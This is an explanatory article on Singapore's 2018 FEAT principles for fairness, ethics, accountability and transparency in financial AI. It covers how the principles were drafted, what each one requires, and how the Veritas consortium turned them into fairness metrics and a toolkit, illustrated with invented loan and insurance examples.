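# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 FEAT principles for AI and data analytics in finance

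## How the regulator and the industry drafted the principles

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) wrote the FEAT principles with senior people from the industry it supervises and published them on 12 November 2018. The fourteen voluntary principles cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. They are meant for firms that offer financial products and services and use artificial intelligence or data analytics to make decisions. A typical example is a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants. Under the principles, such a bank should, among other things, justify any systematic disadvantage its decisions cause, take responsibility for models it buys from outside, and explain a decision to a customer who asks.

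MAS is Singapore's central bank and the regulator of its banks, insurers and other financial firms. It sets monetary policy, watches for weaknesses in the financial system, and also has a mandate to develop the industry. *Creating a unique mobile financial services framework for Myanmar* (2019), a review that compares payment policies, describes that mandate as fostering "a sound and progressive financial services sector" through close working relations between government agencies and firms. MAS was acting on this mandate when it began work on the principles. Finextra's *Singapore's MAS preps guidelines for ethical use of AI and data analytics* mentions a S$27 million grant that MAS had recently offered to promote AI and data analytics in finance, so MAS was funding wider use of these technologies as it set out to define their responsible use.

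Financial firms were already using AI and data analytics widely when MAS released the principles. *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), which the consultancy PwC published a month later, described this adoption but did not separate Singapore from the rest of the world. Leading banks used machine learning in marketing, sales, trading, risk and compliance. Insurers used it to segment clients, support call centres, handle claims and decide whom to insure and on what terms. Asset managers used it for trading, portfolio management and advice. PwC also listed fraud analytics and the monitoring of transactions for money laundering, and gave lending as an example of an online banking service that relied on such tools. Credit scoring and marketing remained central to the later work. According to Li's (2021) webinar slides, the Veritas consortium, which MAS set up in 2019 to turn the principles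 into tests, wrote code for these two uses first.

### The document's terms

MAS used the abbreviation AIDA, for "artificial intelligence or data analytics", to cover technologies that assist or replace human decision-making, whatever method they use. A scorecard that adds points for a steady income and subtracts them for missed payments is simple enough to work out on paper, but it is AIDA because it assists a lending decision. A neural network that does the same job is also AIDA. A firm therefore cannot argue that the principles don't apply because its model is too simple to be AI.

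An AIDA-driven decision is one that AIDA makes or supports. If a loan officer refuses a loan herself after considering the applicant's score, her refusal counts as AIDA-driven because the score supported it.

A data subject is a person or firm that such a decision affects or may affect, including the refused applicant and a bakery whose insurer uses a model to set its premium.

The principles define their scope widely enough to cover many routine systems, and MAS did not expect firms to treat them all alike. Firms may scale their controls to the materiality of a decision, meaning how much it matters, judged by factors such as its impact and degree of automation. For example, a model that rejects mortgage applications with no human review has higher materiality than one that chooses which customers receive an email about a savings account, so a firm would be expected to check it more rigorously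 and more often.

### From announcement to release

MAS announced the project on 2 April 2018, in a release that Mondo Visione published in full as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018). MAS planned to have a guide containing "key principles and best practices" ready by the end of the year. The guide was meant to cover every segment of the financial sector, including fintech firms, and to help firms strengthen their internal governance and reduce the risk of data misuse. *Singapore Pushes For Responsible AI, Big Data Use* (Burroughes, 2018) placed the announcement in the context of wider concern at the time about clients' privacy and their control over their data.

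To "co-create" the guide, as MAS put it, the regulator had assembled a Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency Committee of ten people.

| Member | Role | Post in April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| David Hardoon | Co-chair | Chief Data Officer, MAS |
| Hsieh Fu Hua | Co-chair | Co-founder and adviser, PrimePartners |
| V K Rajah | Special adviser | Senior Counsel, Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
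| Teo Swee Lian | Adviser | Non-executive independent director, SingTel and Avanda Investment Management |
| Raymond Au | Member | Chief Data Scientist and Head of Asia Lab, Allianz |
| Paul Cobban | Member | Chief Data and Transformation Officer, DBS |
| Shameek Kundu | Member | Chief Data Officer, Standard Chartered Bank |
| Richard Lowe | Member | Chief Data Officer, UOB |
| Donald MacDonald | Member | Head of Group Customer Analytics and Decisioning, OCBC Bank |
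| Kelvin Tan | Member | Head of FinTech and Data, SGX |

Only Hardoon held a post at MAS. Hsieh, the industry's co-chair, had earlier chaired the UOB group. The six ordinary members came from four banks, an insurer and SGX, the Singapore stock exchange, and all ran data or analytics work for their employers. They knew what a bank's models do and which checks a bank could realistically carry out, and their own departments would have to carry out whatever checks the guide recommended. The committee had no member from a fintech start-up, although the guide was to cover such firms, and none from a university or a consumer body.

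Hsieh, one of the two co-chairs, said that firms adopting AI to serve customers "must also play their part" in using it responsibly. Hardoon, the other co-chair, said that the technologies could transform finance for the better but could also be misused, and that MAS wanted to encourage innovation while setting conditions for ethical use.

MAS planned to collect the industry's views on the proposed guide in the second quarter of 2018. The law firm BLG, in *Regulators Turn Eye to AI, Data Analytics and Robo-Advice* (2018), told its clients to expect an invitation to comment on a draft then. MAS published the finished document on 12 November, just over seven months after the announcement and within its own deadline.

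MAS managing director Ravi Menon presented the FEAT principles at the Singapore FinTech Festival. According to Connected to India's *Singapore introduces world's first FEAT principles to promote responsible use of AI*, Menon said he had been told that no regulator had worked with its industry to set such guidelines before. He called the text "a living document" that MAS would keep updating as it learned more.

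The OECD's *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, lists the document's three stated aims. MAS wanted to give financial firms foundational principles to consider when using AI and data analytics in decisions, to help them fit the governance of those tools to their own business models and structures, and to promote public confidence and trust in the tools. The first two aims concern firms' internal practices, and the third concerns customers' confidence. Protecting customers from harm is not a stated aim, although several of the principles would have that effect. The OECD classifies the document as self-regulation, a category that covers codes of conduct, guidelines and standards.

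### Who had a say

The principles incorporate feedback from financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academia, according to MAS's November release (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles*, 2018). This wider consultation filled some of the gaps in the committee, since fintech firms and academics could at least comment.

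Consumer groups do not appear on that list, on the committee or in the April plan, in which MAS spoke only of engaging "the industry". However, OpenGov Asia, a news outlet on government technology, reported in its summary of the document that MAS had worked with the financial industry "and other relevant stakeholders". Those stakeholders could include a consumer association, but nobody has named them.

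The absence matters because the principles include promises to customers. For instance, they provide for channels through which a data subject can appeal against a decision, but PwC observed that the original text gave very little guidance on what those channels should be, how a firm should judge an appeal or how thorough a review should be. A body that handles customers' complaints would probably have asked about these points. MAS may have had customers in mind throughout, as a regulator should, but it was the only party involved in the drafting with a duty to consider them.

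It is harder to establish how far the industry shaped the wording. Neither of MAS's releases mentions a published draft or published responses, and no copy of either has been found, though one may exist. Without them, readers cannot compare the text before and after the industry commented or see which requests MAS granted. The public record gives only the names of the people and the kinds of organisation that took part. MAS used a more open procedure for its proposed guidelines on the accountability and conduct of individuals in financial firms, issuing a formal consultation paper on 26 April 2018, the same month it announced the FEAT Committee.

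The finished text is consistent with heavy industry influence but does not demonstrate it. PwC noted that the principles do not define a "justified" disadvantage and leave each firm to settle the matter in its own governance framework. OpenGov Asia noted that firms need not disclose intellectual property or proprietary source code. Both features suit the firms, but a regulator working alone might have written the same. It might have omitted a definition because no single one could fit lenders, insurers and fund managers, and it might have exempted source code because disclosing it would help people game the models.

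The record does support joint authorship in a general sense, and MAS acknowledged it openly. When it announced Veritas a year later, in a release carried by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority of Singapore partners financial industry to create framework*, MAS described the principles as "co-created with the financial industry".

### Singapore's other steps in 2018

MAS was one of several Singapore agencies working on AI governance in 2018. In June, the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the country's data protection law, published a discussion paper on AI and personal data. PwC summarised the paper's focus as "explainable, transparent and fair decisions", which is close to what MAS was drafting for finance. The government also set up an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data that month.

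Remolina and Seah (2019), in *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, described the council as international and led by industry. Its job was to help the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency for the technology and media sectors, engage interested parties on AI governance. The council could call on technical, legal and ethics experts, and on representatives of consumers and civil society. So in the same months that MAS was collecting feedback from the financial industry, the government had at least provided a route for consumers' views in its general work on AI, though the council may not have used it.

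A six-month consultation also began in June 2018. It led to the Model AI Governance Framework, general guidance for companies in any sector, which Singapore launched at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2019. MAS had said in April 2018 that it was working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority on a common understanding of AI governance across sectors. MAS published the financial principles two months before the general framework came out.

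Remolina and Seah's research centre at Singapore Management University had public funding to study these questions. In their view, the general framework follows a method in which government and industry write the guidance together, companies apply it in a pilot stage and report back, and the regulator learns enough about the technology to write rules later if needed. The FEAT Committee fits that description well.

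Civil society did object to this way of drafting, but in response to the PDPC's model framework. In June 2019 the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, made up of data scientists, AI researchers, academics and members of charities, published its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"*. The group pointed out that the framework's acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations, and urged the commission to seek out academics and civil society, perhaps through citizen juries. It made no such complaint about the FEAT principles. It drew on them, and proposed that the commission adopt a broader form of the sixth principle, which holds AIDA-driven decisions to at least the ethical standards of human ones.

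### Whether MAS revised the text

Copies of the principles differ by one word in Principle 7, which concerns who inside a firm must approve the use of AIDA. The summary that Fintech News Singapore copied from the November release uses "the appropriate internal authority", as do PwC and OpenGov Asia. The annex to FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a later report from an international programme on financial inclusion, uses "an appropriate internal authority".

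The change of article is poor evidence of a revision. Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore issues guidelines for use of AI and analytics in finance*, an undated commentary on the release, already has "an". The file that FIGI cites as its source is named "FEAT Principles Final", with no mention of an update. More likely, MAS used one article in the summary attached to its press release and the other in the full document, and each writer copied from whichever they had.

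Better evidence of an update comes from MAS's own website, which later carried the document under a file name ending in "Updated 7 Feb 19". That date would also explain why the Non-Profit Working Group dated the text to 2019. MAS seems to have replaced the file about three months after the release. It is unclear what MAS changed, but the principles themselves cannot have changed much. The copies from 2018 and the later one in FIGI's annex contain the same fourteen principles in the same order, and their wording differs only in that article and some punctuation and spelling.

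## What the fourteen principles ask of firms

MAS wrote each of the fourteen principles as a single sentence and grouped them under fairness (1–4), ethics (5–6), accountability (7–11) and transparency (12–14). The surrounding commentary gives examples. PwC and Fintech News Singapore number the principles from 1 to 14, while FIGI's reprint restarts the numbering under each subheading.

### Materiality and the effort a firm should make

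The MAS document lists seven factors for judging the materiality of a decision, and so how much effort it deserves:

- how far the firm relies on AIDA to make the decision
- how complex the model is
- how far the firm has automated the decision process
- how severe the effects on customers and others could be, and how likely
- how much money is at stake
- what the regulatory consequences could be
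- what recourse people have if the decision goes against them

A simple model can therefore be highly material if, for instance, it refuses loans automatically. The last factor also gives firms a reason to handle complaints well, because a wrong decision does less harm if the customer can easily get it reversed.

MAS's list of seven factors has no weights or thresholds, so each firm grades its own systems. *Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021), written for the Bank for International Settlements, compares guidance on AI from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions and suggests that supervisors do some of the grading. A model that assesses creditworthiness would then face stricter requirements and closer scrutiny from supervisors than a customer-support chatbot. A bank using MAS's factors would probably rank the two models in the same order, but it would decide for itself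 how much more checking the credit model needs.

### Fairness: Principles 1 to 4

Lenders and insurers have always treated some customers differently from others. An insurer charges a careful driver less than a reckless one, and a bank lends to people it expects to repay. PwC considered it good that machine learning lets firms divide customers into very small segments, because firms can then offer each segment something suitable. OpenGov Asia described the fear that algorithms that sort people into groups will perpetuate old discrimination.

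Under Principle 1, a firm's decisions based on artificial intelligence and data analytics (AIDA) should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify those decisions. An applicant who is refused a loan because a clerk mistyped her salary has not been systematically disadvantaged, but she can appeal under Principle 10. If the model refuses most applicants who work freelance, the bank would need to justify that pattern. It might do so by showing that freelancers have defaulted more often on this kind of loan.

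Principle 2 applies the same test to a model's inputs, so a firm that uses a personal attribute such as age or gender should have a good reason. In one MAS example, age is a justified input for a model that selects retirement products, because a suitable product depends on how many years the customer has left to save. In another, a firm keeps gender out of its hiring model.

European insurance guidance is stricter on this point. According to Prenio and Yong, the EU's insurance authority expects insurers' pricing factors to both correlate with risk and have a causal link to it. Under MAS's wording, an insurer could try to justify an attribute by correlation alone.

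An attribute can influence a model's results even when it is not an input. A hiring model that never receives an applicant's gender can still favour men if it gives higher scores to people without career breaks. A firm using this model would satisfy Principle 2 because it never entered gender, but it would still have to justify the outcome under Principle 1. Prenio and Yong report a related warning from BaFin, the German regulator, that models can predict changes in people's lifestyles from their spending without any data on the changes themselves.

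Under Principle 3, firms should regularly review and validate their data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias. Such bias often comes from old records. Prenio and Yong cite a credit-scoring example from Luxembourg's regulator, in which a model gives low scores to people from a poorly represented group because it has learned that such applicants rarely received loans in the past. The lender may be turning away profitable customers, so it also has a commercial reason to look for this bias.

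Firms checking a model's accuracy must also decide which errors matter most, a choice MAS left to them. An insurer can tune a fraud model to catch more false claims or to flag fewer honest ones, but improving one often worsens the other.

Under Principle 4, firms regularly review their models' decisions to make sure the models behave as designed and intended. MAS gives the example of a firm starting a review because a model's assumptions have failed, which can happen without any change to the model. Prenio and Yong cite the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which observed that the data behind a model can shift when consumers change their behaviour, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A lender whose model assumed steady salaries would have needed to recheck it in early 2020, regardless of when the next review was due. MAS didn't specify how often regular reviews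 should happen, so a firm would decide according to the decision's materiality.

### Ethics: Principles 5 and 6

Under Principle 5, firms should keep their use of AIDA in line with their own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct. Under Principle 6, AIDA-driven decisions should meet at least the same ethical standards as human ones. PwC called this approach pragmatic, since there was no globally recognised AI ethics framework for MAS to adopt. If a bank's code forbids staff to press expensive loans on customers in difficulty, its marketing model should not target those customers with such loans either. Similarly, a firm that tells its managers to disregard gender when hiring should not let a hiring model use it.

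Ethics covers more than fairness. A firm could treat all its customers alike and still wrong them, for example by using illegally obtained information, as Prenio and Yong mention. They also raise the question of whether a firm should use AI for a given purpose at all, and note that the Dutch central bank wants firms to set out their objectives and standards for adopting AI in an ethical code. Under Principle 5, a Singapore firm would have to consider that question only if its own values required it to.

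Principles 5 and 6 depend on standards that firms already have, and those may be low. Principle 5 requires little of a firm with a weak code of conduct. Principle 6 is more demanding, but its minimum is the standard applied to human decisions. A bank that has long tolerated prejudiced lending by its loan officers could argue that an equally prejudiced model meets that standard. The bank would have to rely on Principle 1 to identify what was wrong with both the officers' lending and the model.

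### Accountability inside the firm: Principles 7 to 9

Under Principle 7, an appropriate internal authority approves the use of AIDA in decisions. Which authority is appropriate depends on how material the decision is. In the MAS document's example, the chief executive or the board approves AIDA for highly material decisions. A department head could presumably approve a model that sorts marketing emails.

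Principle 8 makes firms accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build, so a bank cannot answer a complaint by blaming its supplier. Firms may find this principle hard to follow because suppliers can use intellectual property rights to limit what customers learn about their products. Prenio and Yong list a firm's poor understanding of how a bought model works among the risks of relying on third parties. PwC advised firms to apply Principle 8 together with MAS's existing guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk, and to include AIDA products in their registers of outsourced services.

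Under Principle 9, firms should proactively make management and the board aware of how they use AIDA. Prenio and Yong propose a test of whether a firm has explained a model well enough. If board members without technical training can grasp the general idea, supervisors most likely can too.

These three principles make the firm answerable but do not specify who in it is responsible. Prenio and Yong give the example of an algorithm that keeps refusing loans to black applicants from one postcode, and ask whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive is responsible. PwC suggested that Singapore firms consult the guidelines on individual accountability that MAS was then drafting, and write Principles 7 to 9 into the same internal framework.

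None of the fourteen principles mentions record-keeping, but PwC recommended that firms document every AI model, including its input data and software libraries. Without these records, a firm would struggle to show later what it had approved and why.

### Accountability to customers: Principles 10 and 11

Under Principle 10, firms should give data subjects channels to enquire about, appeal against and request reviews of AIDA-driven decisions that affect them. Under Principle 11, a firm reviewing a decision should take into account any verified and relevant extra data that the data subject provides. As PwC noted, MAS did not explain what makes data verified or relevant.

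The two principles also help the firm get decisions right, because a customer often knows that a record is out of date before the bank does. According to OpenGov Asia, MAS wanted AIDA-driven decisions, especially those with a significant impact, to rest on as accurate an understanding of the data subject as possible, and better communication with customers was one way to achieve that.

Prenio and Yong observe that this practice is not totally new. US consumers have a legal right to obtain their credit report from a credit reporting agency and to have mistakes in it fixed. That right covers the information behind a credit score. MAS's two principles also cover the decision itself, and they apply to every kind of AIDA-driven decision, including insurance premiums and rejected claims, but they give customers no legal right.

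The principles do not require a human to carry out the review. Prenio and Yong found that guidance on fairness and ethics generally calls for people to be involved, either in individual decisions or in designing a system and checking it later. A Singapore bank could follow the wording of Principles 10 and 11 by correcting an applicant's data and running the model again. That would be enough if her salary had been mistyped, but it would not help if she complained that the model itself treated her unfairly.

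### Transparency and the risk of gaming: Principles 12 to 14

Under Principle 12, firms should tell data subjects, without being asked, that they use AIDA, as part of their general communication. A notice on a website or an application form would fit that description. The stated purpose is to increase public confidence.

Firms give the remaining information only when a data subject requests it. Under Principle 13, they explain clearly what data they use to make decisions about that person and how it affects those decisions. Under Principle 14, they explain how the decisions may affect that person. A customer who never asks may therefore know only that a model was involved.

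PwC took Principles 13 and 14 to mean that firms should explain a model's inputs and possible outputs in clear, non-technical language. It warned that following them fully would require significant changes to firms' client-facing systems, and perhaps to the models. Some models, such as neural networks, combine many variables in complex ways. Prenio and Yong note that this makes it hard to tell a customer in simple terms how her data affected a decision. To follow Principle 13, a bank might choose a simpler model for lending, even if a more complex one predicted defaults slightly better. The EU's insurance authority recommends this choice for high-impact uses, but MAS left the choice to firms.

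MAS also warned that excessive transparency could confuse people or give them unintended opportunities to exploit or manipulate models. For example, if a bank revealed that its fraud system holds any transfer above S$5,000 to a new payee, honest customers would gain little, and thieves would send smaller amounts to avoid the hold.

The document illustrates the balance with a firm that decides separately how open to be about each of its two AI systems. The firm explains nothing about its fraud-detection model because an explanation would help people evade detection. It does tell callers that its phone operator is an AI, because they may well want to know and knowing does not enable them to cheat the firm.

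The exemption for source code follows the same reasoning. A refused applicant wants to know which facts counted against her, and a bank can tell her that in a few sentences without disclosing its code, which most customers could not read.

Even a plain explanation can help someone game a model. PwC suggested that banks and insurers offer simple simulation tools that let customers change an income figure, for example, and see how the result changes. Applicants could learn from such a tool that they should pay off a credit card before applying, but they could also learn how much income to invent. A bank could reduce this risk by verifying the figures applicants supply, which would let it explain more about its lending model than about its fraud model.

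### An invented example: a refused personal loan

Suppose a bank buys a machine-learning model to decide personal loan applications. The model approves or refuses most applicants without human involvement. Mei, a freelance designer, applies for S$15,000 and receives a refusal within a minute.

Long before she applied, the bank should have rated these decisions as highly material, because the process is almost fully automated and a refusal can do real harm to someone who needs the money. Its chief executive or board would therefore have approved the model (Principle 7) after staff explained what it does and where it might fail (Principle 9). The bank could not have left the testing to the supplier, because it is also accountable for models it buys (Principle 8).

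In tests, the bank finds that the model refuses freelancers more often than employees with the same income. It must justify the gap or remove it (Principle 1). Its records show that freelancers' incomes vary more and that they have missed more payments, so it concludes that some gap is justified. But the records contain few freelancers, so the bank decides to check the model's accuracy for them every three months (Principle 3). It also removes marital status from the inputs because it finds no good reason to use it (Principle 2) and its code of conduct already forbids loan officers to consider it (Principles 5 and 6). Once the model is in use, staff compare its decisions with what the bank intended (Principle 4).

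Mei has read on the application form that the bank uses automated models to assess applications (Principle 12). After the refusal, she asks for an explanation. The bank tells her that it used her income over the past twelve months, her existing debts and her repayment history, and that her low income counted most heavily against her (Principle 13). It does not give her the formula or the exact score she needed. She also asks how the refusal will affect her, and the bank explains that her current account will not change but that she must wait three months before applying for another loan (Principle 14).

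Mei is surprised that the income figure is about half of what she earned. The bank had counted only payments into her account there, while her largest client pays into an account at another bank. She asks for a review (Principle 10) and sends her latest tax assessment and statements from the other account. The bank confirms with the issuers that the documents are genuine, which makes the data verified. The data is also relevant, since income was the main reason for the refusal, so the bank must take it into account (Principle 11). A letter from a friend vouching for her honesty would probably not qualify, although no MAS rule excludes it.

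A loan officer now assesses the application with the corrected income. The bank has gone beyond the wording of the principles by putting a human in charge of the review. It should still monitor the officer's work because, as Prenio and Yong describe, a reviewer may be tempted to accept a model's result to avoid justifying a different view. The officer may approve the loan or find that Mei's debts are too high even for her true income. Principle 11 entitles her to have the new data considered, but the bank can still refuse her after considering it fairly.

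The model has probably underestimated other freelancers' incomes too, for as long as the bank has used it, because many of them receive payments at several banks. If so, the gap in refusals that the bank had justified by missed payments stems partly from missing data, and the bank would need to review that justification under Principle 1. None of the fourteen principles calls for a bank to pass what it learns from appeals to the people who review its models. Without that step, a bank could correct Mei's record and keep refusing other freelancers for the same reason.

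## How firms tested and applied the principles

A year after MAS released the FEAT principles, it had set neither a minimum standard for meeting them nor a procedure for evaluating and verifying a firm's systems, Tan (2019) reported in *MAS, financial institutions form Veritas to build trust in AI*. MAS formed the Veritas consortium in November 2019 to develop both. Most of the public evidence on how the principles work in practice comes from the consortium's trials, and the rest comes from a review of selected firms that MAS published in June 2022.

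### Who joined Veritas, and why

The consortium started with 17 members. MAS (2019) listed itself, the accounting firm EY, the start-up supporter SGInnovate and 14 financial institutions, including DBS, UOB, HSBC, Standard Chartered, AXA and Swiss Re. Eight more members had joined by May 2020, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics*. Neither the founding consortium nor the earlier FEAT Committee included a consumer body.

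David Hardoon, who had co-chaired that committee, told Tan that Veritas was a precaution and that no case of AI discrimination had prompted it. He expected the members to agree on a common checklist, while the minimum threshold for passing could vary by institution, industry and country. "MAS doesn't want to dictate," he said. The firms would therefore help set the standard for judging their own models, much as they had helped write the principles.

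HSBC and UOB led the first trials. When the first phase ended, HSBC (2021) said the project fitted its global data strategy and its aim of putting AI principles into practice. The same announcement also described the growth of the bank's online investing services, so taking part evidently had some publicity value. UOB worked with the AI company Element AI. DigiconAsia reported that the two would develop metrics for judging whether the data and models behind credit scores for unsecured loans were fair.

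### The fairness method, step by step

Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* records the question MAS put to the people who were to write the method: if society demands that a bank use AI fairly, "what is the bank to actually do?" Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches ethical AI, spent 2020 working on an answer with Element AI, EY, HSBC, UOB and Firemark Labs, part of the insurer IAG.

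They produced 18 questions with extensive guidance. McCalman (2021) explains in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* that the people responsible for a system answer the questions, and an independent assessor then judges how well the system matches the four fairness principles. It seems the assessor can come from inside the firm, since the process in Li's slides leads to a self-assessment report and feedback from internal stakeholders before any external reporting.

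The questions fall into five parts, which the consortium labelled A to E.

**In Part A, the system's owners describe its objectives and context.** They set out what the system is for, whom it could help or harm, and what they would count as fair. McCalman calls this staking a claim. The method doesn't supply a definition of fairness because reasonable definitions conflict. For example, an employer might use gender quotas to offset past discrimination, or hide applicants' gender from the people doing the hiring. Both policies have thoughtful defenders, but they lead to different hires.

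The assessor checks whether the system meets the objectives its owners chose, not whether those objectives were the right ones. A bank that keeps everything private could therefore choose an undemanding objective and pass. McCalman hoped that firms would share parts of their assessments so that customers, ethics panels and regulators could challenge them.

In Part B, the owners examine data and models for the unintended bias that firms should minimise under Principle 3, such as bias learned from old records.

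In **Part C**, the owners measure disadvantage by turning the harms and benefits from Part A into fairness metrics, numbers that compare how the system treats different groups. McCalman admits this is difficult. Most standard metrics count every harm as equally bad, but a cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a wealthy customer and may be a disaster for someone short of money. There is also no settled way to weigh the harm of wrongly refusing one person a loan against the benefit of granting one to someone else.

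In Part D, the owners explain why the system needs each personal attribute it uses, such as age or nationality. They can support the explanation by running the model without the attribute and comparing the results.

**Part E: examine system monitoring.** The assessor looks at whether the firm would notice if the system stopped meeting its objectives once in use.

A large bank may have hundreds of models, and answering all 18 questions for each could be an impossible amount of work. McCalman says the method therefore recommends full assessments for the riskiest systems and shorter ones for the rest, and a bank might exempt models that only inform future research. The risk rating is based on much the same factors that MAS gave for materiality, along with how many people a system affects.

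### An invented calculation

This example uses invented figures to show what Part C produces. A bank tests a loan model on 800 employees and 400 freelancers, all of whom would repay.

| | Employees | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 400 |
| Model approves | 640 (80%) | 280 (70%) |
| Model refuses | 160 (20%) | 120 (30%) |

The fairness metric here is the difference between the two approval rates among people who would repay:

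640/800 − 280/400 = 80% − 70% = 10 percentage points

Specialists call this comparison "equal opportunity". To close the gap without refusing more employees, the bank would have to approve 40 more of these freelancers, for a total of 320 out of 400.

The metric does not show whether the gap is justified. Freelancers may have shorter credit histories, which make it harder for the bank to identify the reliable ones even after a reasonable effort. Or the bank may be overlooking income that they receive through other banks, as it did with Mei in the earlier example. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but in the second the bank could reduce it by collecting better data and would struggle to defend not doing so. Someone has to investigate the cause and then decide whether it justifies the gap under Principle 1.

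Even the 10 points would be less certain in practice, because a bank never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this from the borrowers it accepted or leave the refused applicants out of the test.

Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer, described Veritas in 2020 as the first industry-wide collaboration to offer "a mathematical way to validate" systems against the principles, Finextra reported. This description fits Part C well enough, but the other parts consist mostly of written reasons, whose quality an assessor has to judge.

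### The first cases: marketing and credit scoring

The consortium published the method, two case studies and open-source code in January 2021. MAS's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presented the work as a success but gave no figures for either case study.

HSBC, Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs examined the marketing of a personal loan. They reasoned that if marketing leads someone to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought, the marketing system is partly responsible for the consequences. Their metrics therefore included how much the campaign raised the default rate relative to "walk in" customers, both overall and in groups at particular risk. By this reasoning, a campaign can treat people unfairly by selecting them for a loan they cannot afford, as well as by excluding them.

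The team also considered foreign nationals, whose loan applications the bank had approved less often in the past. A model that learned from those records could disadvantage them further. Jamieson and Lai (2021), in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, report the study's finding that ignoring nationality would raise the rejection rate for foreign nationals. The team concluded that using nationality was justified and considered adjusting the threshold for foreign nationals to offset the bias in the data. For monitoring, HSBC proposed an analysis before each campaign, checks on the system's output while it ran and a review by senior managers at the end.

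This result is useful because it contradicts the common assumption that removing a personal attribute makes a model fairer. But it came from a simulation, so it does not show how often the same would happen in real campaigns.

UOB and Element AI handled the credit-scoring case. Jamieson and Lai do not discuss its results, and MAS says in its announcement only that the method had been developed for credit scoring.

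The consortium used synthetic and open data because a full assessment would have revealed a bank's priorities, performance and customer profiles to its competitors. McCalman adds that banks in the team internally assessed similar systems of their own to make sure the published studies were informative about real ones. Those assessments would be better evidence than the simulations, but they remained private. Jamieson and Lai concluded in March 2021 that it "remains to be seen" how the fairness principles would fare outside simulated studies.

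### The second phase and an insurance case

In February 2022 the consortium, which then had 27 members, published five white papers and a software toolkit. MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Publishes Assessment Methodologies* (2022) describes a checklist covering all the FEAT principles, a revised fairness method and new methods for the other principles. The ethics and accountability method adds measurements to the qualitative checks firms already made. The transparency method helps a firm decide whether and how fully to explain a model's predictions, and whether to explain them to staff or to outsiders.

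| Published | Firms | Principles tested | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | UOB, Element AI | Fairness | Credit scoring |
| 2021 | HSBC, Gradient Institute, Firemark Labs | Fairness | Loan marketing |
| 2022 | Swiss Re, Accenture | Fairness | Life insurance underwriting |
| 2022 | UOB, AXA, Accenture | Ethics and accountability | Customer marketing, insurance fraud detection |
| 2022 | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | Transparency | Credit scoring, customer marketing |

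The underwriting case has the clearest public result. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that wants to sell life insurance to its existing customers. The insurer uses a model, tested on synthetic data, to select which customers to offer simplified underwriting, a quicker way to obtain cover. The model's typical unfair error is a false negative, in which a qualifying customer does not get the offer.

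The insurer decided that the rate of these errors should not differ by more than 20% between groups. It took that limit from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The model passed for ethnicity but failed for gender because it appeared to miss qualified men more often than women at a similar level of risk. The insurer then set separate approval thresholds for men and women, which brought the difference within the limit.

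Swiss Re applied the 20% limit to error rates, whereas the original four-fifths rule compares selection rates, and this choice can determine whether a model passes. In the invented loan example, freelancers' approval rate is 87.5% of employees' (70 divided by 80), which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the model wrongly refuses freelancers one and a half times as often (30% against 20%), which exceeds Swiss Re's limit. A bank that chose its metric after seeing the results could pick one that its model passed. McCalman preferred owners to state their objectives and measures at the design stage, which would make this harder.

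The remedy also makes gender part of the decision, so a real insurer would have to justify using it under Principle 2. Swiss Re noted that privacy rules encourage firms to collect as little personal information as possible, but an insurer that does not record ethnicity cannot easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups alike. It also asked regulators to clarify how fairness requirements for AI should relate to those for other methods. Swiss Re expected consumers ultimately to pay for assessments, which was one of its reasons for matching the depth of an assessment to the risk.

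### The toolkit and trials inside firms

The toolkit automates the measurements. A developer loads a model's predictions, the true outcomes and the relevant personal attributes, then chooses a metric and a threshold. The credit-scoring example on *veritastool*, PyPI's download page for the first version, compares applicants by sex and marital status, using equal opportunity as the metric. The software also shows how much accuracy a fairer model would lose and how the results change when the model leaves out an attribute.

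OCBC provides the most specific evidence that a bank adopted the software for its own work. It was not a founding member of Veritas, although one of its executives sat on the FEAT Committee, and it joined for the second phase. iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit* reports that the bank adapted the toolkit to fit the systems its data scientists already used. The data scientists found the toolkit too slow, as a fairness check on 10 million rows took about an hour and 40 minutes. OCBC cut this to 10 minutes and gave the improved code back to the project in September 2022.

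Andrea Pisoni, OCBC's head of data science, said that developers try many versions of a model and want to check each one, but won't if every check takes hours. A bank that ran a single assessment for show would have had little reason to make the checks faster. But the report describes the speed of the checks and does not mention any model that OCBC changed because of them.

Version 2.0, released in June 2023, extended the software to ethics, accountability and transparency. By then the consortium had 31 members, and seven institutions had tried building the Veritas method into their internal governance: BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB. According to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023), they learned that a firm needs a consistent framework across the countries where it works, controls that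 vary with risk, and training for its AI staff. These lessons are sensible but general, and MAS's announcement does not include the pilots' findings on any particular model.

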